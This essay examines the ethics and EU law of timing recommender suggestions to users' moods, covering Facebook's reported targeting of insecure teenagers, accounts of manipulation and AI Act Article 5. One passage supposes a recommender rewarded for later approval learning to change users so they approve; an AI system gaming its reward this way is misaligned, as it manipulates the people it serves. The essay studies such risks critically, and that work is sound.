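Software that can detect when a teenager has had enough of a feed could probably also detect when the same teenager is most likely to buy something. A company could use dynamic timing to suggest a break or to sell a product, so trials of prompts and breaks can't show whether the company should use dynamic timing at all. Philosophers have worked on parts of this question, and European Union law now settles some of it.

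### The argument for dynamic timing

No single author makes the whole case, but several have supplied parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People's aims, and their capacity to act on them, vary through the day.
2. A profile built from someone's past behaviour does not show which of their aims matters to them now.
3. The same suggestion can therefore help a person at one moment and harm them at another.
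4. Every system that makes suggestions already makes them at some time or other, so none is neutral about timing.
5. If a system can't avoid choosing a time, it should choose the one that best serves the person, which may be never.

The conclusion is that systems should time their suggestions to a person's state.

The trial of one-minute tasks by Hassanzadeh and colleagues supports the first premise, since people needed space to exercise and spare attention to do a mental exercise. People also only partly control their attention. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, distinguish attention that something grabs, such as an alarm, from attention that a person directs on purpose.

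For the second premise, *Recommended Selves* gives the example of someone who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos, or think them a waste of time, or have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Current profiles do update, and X's ranking, for example, takes account of what a user did minutes ago. But detecting a change in someone's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal what they are trying to do.

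Horvitz's rule for interruptions relies on the third premise, because it makes the harm of a suggestion depend on what the user is doing. The fourth appears in Cosmos Institute's essay *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, which points out that recommenders control "how and when" options appear, as well as which ones. It adds that people have always lived inside systems, such as law and schooling, that make some choices easier than others.

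None of these authors states the fifth premise, which the argument needs because the others show only that timing matters. The weakest step comes after that premise, because a system has to choose some time but doesn't have to study its user to do so. A newspaper arrives at breakfast without anyone checking the reader's mood. An app could likewise send one message a day at an hour the user has picked, or wait until the user asks. The argument therefore supports dynamic timing only where knowing the person's state improves the suggestion enough to justify finding it out. The trials so far are of limited help in judging this, since they mostly measured whether people responded.

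### The teenagers who needed "a confidence boost"

The most serious objection is that a company that knows enough to tell when a person is receptive can also tell when they are vulnerable. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document stated that the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure" from what they posted and whom they interacted with. It also described how advertisers could reach children as young as 14 when they needed "a confidence boost". According to SFist (2017), two Facebook executives in Australia had written the document, reportedly as part of a pitch to a major bank.

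In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the article's premise misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that it had never used the analysis to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had bypassed its usual review.

In 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified to American senators that the company had targeted teenagers in this way. She said advertisers think a good time to pitch a product is "when people don't feel good about themselves", as quoted in MediaCat's *Is it unethical to target people based on their emotions?* Her example was a girl who deletes a photograph of herself and then sees an advertisement for a beauty product, according to TweakTown's *Facebook whistleblower claims Meta exploited depressed teens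 with targeted ads*. In an internal chat shown at the hearing, someone confirmed that Facebook was researching the emotional state of young mothers. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and referred to its 2017 statement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*.

The document and the chat are good evidence that people at Facebook studied users' emotions and thought advertisers would be interested. They don't establish that the company ever sold an advertisement on that basis. The main evidence for that is Wynn-Williams's account, which Meta disputes. The company's point about aggregated data is less reassuring than it sounds, because an advertiser who learned that teenagers generally feel worst on Sunday evenings could buy space then without knowing how any one of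 them felt.

A possible reply is to let a system use signs of weakness, such as distress or exhaustion, to hold a suggestion back, but not to send one it would otherwise have withheld. This would rule out the beauty advertisement. It would also rule out some helpful messages, such as a nudge to ring a friend, unless the person had asked for them beforehand.

A company could drop the rule if it wanted to. Once a system has estimated who is distressed, a manager can reverse the rule without collecting new data. The engineer Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, expects that if an improved recommender reduced viewing, the platform would soon ask a product manager to "balance" users' interests against engagement. It would be safer not to estimate distress at all unless the user wants the system to act on it.

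### Surveillance, paternalism and lost skill

A system that responds to mood has to monitor people for signs of it. The usual reply is that useful timing often doesn't require information about mood. A calendar shows when a meeting ends, and users can name the hours when they want to be left alone. But people often ignore such settings, which tempts designers to go back to guessing.

Guesses about a user's mood are also poor. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, repeat the law's "serious concerns" about the science of reading emotions, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Better sensors might make the guesses more accurate, but they would worsen the privacy problem because accurate readings reveal more about the user.

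*Recommended Selves* discusses another worry, raised by the philosopher Casey Doyle. Amazon's Halo wristband estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. Doyle argues that someone who simply accepts the band's reading that they are angry has given up responsibility for making up their own mind. *Recommended Selves* replies that people can treat such readings as one piece of evidence and think them over. That reply works for a wristband that displays its readings. In dynamic timing, the system acts on the reading without showing it to the user, who sees only a message, or nothing, and so has no chance to disagree.

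The charge of paternalism is that the company decides what is good for people. Defenders of timing can draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. A smoker who is trying to stop wants a cigarette but would rather not want one. Helping the smoker resist serves an aim the smoker already has.

This answer is good when people have stated the aim, but weaker when the system has inferred it. *Recommended Selves* gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would really like to paint. Suppose software inferred this from her viewing and began to send her notices about art courses after bad days at work. The inference might be right, but the software would be pushing her towards one side of a major life decision at times when she was less able to judge it calmly.

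Relying only on stated aims also has a drawback. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. A system that used only her stated interests would not have made those suggestions. This is a reason to allow unexpected suggestions, provided that they aren't timed for moments when the person will find it hard to say no.

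Schuster and Lazar worry that people may lose the ability to direct their own attention. They call judicious attention a moral skill and argue that recommenders can interfere with how people develop and use it. A recommender can point people towards the right things for the wrong reasons or to the wrong degree. Someone whose phone always prompts them to ring their mother may ring more often but become worse at noticing when she needs a call. Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about deliberation, which people learn only by practising.

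However, people can hardly sort through so much information unaided, and some help leaves the skill intact, just as pilots who use an autopilot still know how to fly. Schuster and Lazar themselves suggest that generative AI could filter information to support good attention. A timed prompt might do this if it became rarer as the person improved. A trial could test for this by switching the prompts off and comparing how well people managed with how well others did who had never had them.

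### The same offer at three moments

Accounts of manipulation disagree about what makes an influence wrong. Suppose a delivery company offers 20% off a curry to a customer who likes curry but is trying to spend less on takeaways. The company might send the offer at 12:15 pm, as people start thinking about lunch. It might instead send the same message at 11:45 pm, because its records show that this customer orders more freely when tired, or early one evening, just after software has judged from the customer's typing that they are upset.

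| Account of manipulation | At lunchtime | Late at night | After signs of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | No | No, since the customer can read the offer and refuse | Only if distress stops them thinking about it |
| It exploits a weakness | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is hidden influence | Hardly, since anyone could guess the reason for the timing | Yes, unless the company explains the timing | Yes, unless the company explains the timing |

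The view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning best fits techniques such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. The European Commission describes these as getting round a person's rational defences. This view doesn't capture what is wrong with the midnight offer, which the customer can read as easily then as at noon. One could answer that people reason badly at midnight, but then the objection is that the company exploits a weakness.

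That second account explains why timing a suggestion to the customer's hunger at noon is unobjectionable, since hunger is much more of a reason to buy food than being upset is. But applying it requires knowing how the company chose the moment. A quarter to midnight may be lunchtime for a nurse on a night shift. A program might also have chosen that hour only because orders were high then, without anyone at the company knowing that the customers were tired.

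Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose work *Recommended Selves* summarises, combine the second and third accounts. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends, and the Facebook document is one of their examples. Secrecy makes such influence harder to resist, but a company could take advantage of a customer openly, by beginning the message "You seem upset, so here is 20% off". Hidden influence can also be harmless, as when a company uses a secret model to send a suggestion at 12.15 instead of 12.30 because that time works better.

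Exploitation therefore seems to matter more than secrecy. On that view, the lunchtime offer is acceptable, but the one sent after signs of distress is wrong. The late-night offer is also wrong for this customer because it exploits a desire they are trying to resist. It would be much less objectionable for someone who enjoys midnight curries and doesn't want to give them up.

The offer made after signs of distress could even be ethical if it served the person's own aims. Some people forget to eat when they are upset. If one of them had asked the app to suggest dinner at such times, the company would be helping, even though it would make the same inference and send the same words at the same moment. Because the offer would read the same in both cases, a regulator would have to see the rule that selected the moment and check whether the customer had agreed to it.

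### Conditions for acceptable timing

The simplest way to respect people's aims is to let users state their own. Vendrov and Nixon proposed one recommender that would let users describe long-term goals, such as getting fitter or spending more time with friends, and another that would aim for the emotional state a user wants to be in. *Recommended Selves* discusses "middleware", in which outside organisations curate a user's feed in place of the platform. Applied to timing, this would mean that whoever profits from an interruption no longer decides when it happens. But stated goals are vague. Wanting to spend more time with friends doesn't settle whether an invitation should interrupt an hour of work.

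Another proposal would judge suggestions by what people think of them later. The research group Forethought has sketched a recommender that would rank items by what users would endorse having seen days or weeks afterwards, as Griffith describes. With invented figures, this could change the timing of the curry offer:

| Result of 1,000 offers | Lunchtime | Late at night |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 80 | 120 |
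| Customers glad of their order a week later | 60 | 36 |
| Customers who regret it | 20 | 84 |

A system that maximises orders sends the offer late at night, while one that maximises orders people are still glad they placed sends it at lunchtime. If each regretted order cancels out one that somebody was glad of, the late-night offer scores −48. Sending nothing scores zero, so a system that could send the offer only at night should not send it.

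Few people would answer a survey about a curry, but a company could use the answers it got to estimate how other customers would respond. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends this when direct answers are missing, and suggests that platforms could also ask small groups of users to deliberate about what serves people in the long run. It treats widespread regret as a sign that a design is failing its users.

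Judging a suggestion by whether the person later endorses it also has problems. People can't endorse or regret an offer they never received, so ratings of individual suggestions don't directly show whether it would have been better to make no offer. A company could get round this by withholding some offers at random and asking everyone how their week had gone. People may also excuse a purchase because they don't like to think they were foolish. And a system rewarded for approval weeks later might learn to change customers so that they approve, which would be a form of user tampering.

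Who would pay for it also matters. Griffith once built a recommender for a job site, where employers paid for listings and wanted good matches as much as the applicants did. Griffith attributes the recommender's success with simple technology to those shared incentives. Yet for a time the free recommendations drew so many people away from the site's paid search page that they cost the company thousands of dollars a day. A business funded by attention would have a stronger reason to prefer the late-night offer.

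Openness about timing would help customers defend themselves, as long as the explanation was specific. *Recommended Selves* objects to phrases such as "users like you", which don't explain how the users are alike. In one example, a progressive Muslim woman concludes from her feed that she behaves like a conservative one, when the system may only have used her address. A vague explanation of timing could similarly lead someone to think that a randomly timed message was sent because they had seemed lonely. Having to give the real reason would probably also deter some companies, since few would want to admit waiting until a customer was tired.

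A setting that turns off timed suggestions protects people only if they can use it before they are vulnerable. Someone who can decide at breakfast to receive no offers after ten at night is better protected than someone who has to find the setting at midnight. The setting should also stop the system from inferring a person's state, but still allow messages about an order already on its way.

Finally, the system has to be able to withhold a suggestion, and the people who run it must not lose out when it does. If a team's bonus depends on the number of messages opened, the team will eventually find a reason to send one. An outside auditor could check how often the system had an opportunity to send something and didn't, especially when it estimated that the user was tired or upset.

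Not every suggestion needs to meet all these conditions. For an offer timed by the clock, an honest explanation and an easy way to refuse seem enough. If a system uses a person's distress or exhaustion to time suggestions, the person should also have asked for this in advance, and saying nothing should be a real option. Asking people later whether they endorse the suggestions is better for checking how such a system is working than for justifying its use, because they answer only after any harm has been done.

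### What Article 5 of the AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Two of the bans cover manipulation and exploitation, even when it is unintentional. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

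Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It again requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to decide, because such people are presumed to be less able to protect themselves already. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under the first ban.

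A third ban, Article 5(1)(f), forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under this rule, a call centre may use software to track its customers' anger but not its employees'.

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms, user preferences and controls. A music service may infer its listeners' moods and choose songs to match, provided it avoids too many depressing ones. An alert that tells a drowsy driver to rest is also acceptable. But the Commission considers it manipulation when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

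That last example is close to the curry offer sent after signs of distress, but Article 5 also requires significant harm, which one discounted curry would hardly cause. Hundreds of offers to someone with an eating disorder might, because the Commission considers cumulative effects and the vulnerability of those affected. The case Wynn-Williams described could be stronger, since the girl's age makes the second ban relevant and the guidelines list body dissatisfaction and eating disorders among the serious harms to young people. Even then, the authorities would need to show a plausible link between the timing, her behaviour and the harm.

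The rules on emotion recognition also leave a gap, because they apply only to emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes the way someone types but not the meaning of what they write. A company that detected distress from typing rhythm would be running a high-risk system, with extra legal duties, but those duties would not apply if it detected the same distress from the words of a message. They would not apply to the late-night offer either, because the law classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. That exclusion makes sense for systems that detect fatigue in drivers, but it also covers a company that sells to people because they are tired.

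It is also unclear how the first ban applies to a system that learns by trial and error when a person is vulnerable. The Commission says the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system has learned without anyone intending it. It exempts behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions against likely harms. A system that learned to make suggestions at midnight because they were profitable then might fit either description.

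The guidelines are more permissive about hidden influence that benefits people. One example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The guidelines place it outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The example does not mention whether the smokers had agreed to this, which would matter to someone who objects to paternalism.

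Courts may read the law differently. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says the guidelines are non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Union's Court of Justice. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a regulation passed in July 2026 added two bans to Article 5, and these took effect on 2 December. The bans don't affect the timing of suggestions, because they deal with apps that create fake nude images and with child sexual abuse material, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

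Other laws may prohibit more than the AI Act does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with data protection law and the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it has respected Article 5, but these laws also impose their own duties. European consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. A customer who objected to the midnight curry offer would probably have a better chance under consumer law than under the AI Act, provided they found out why the offer came when it did.
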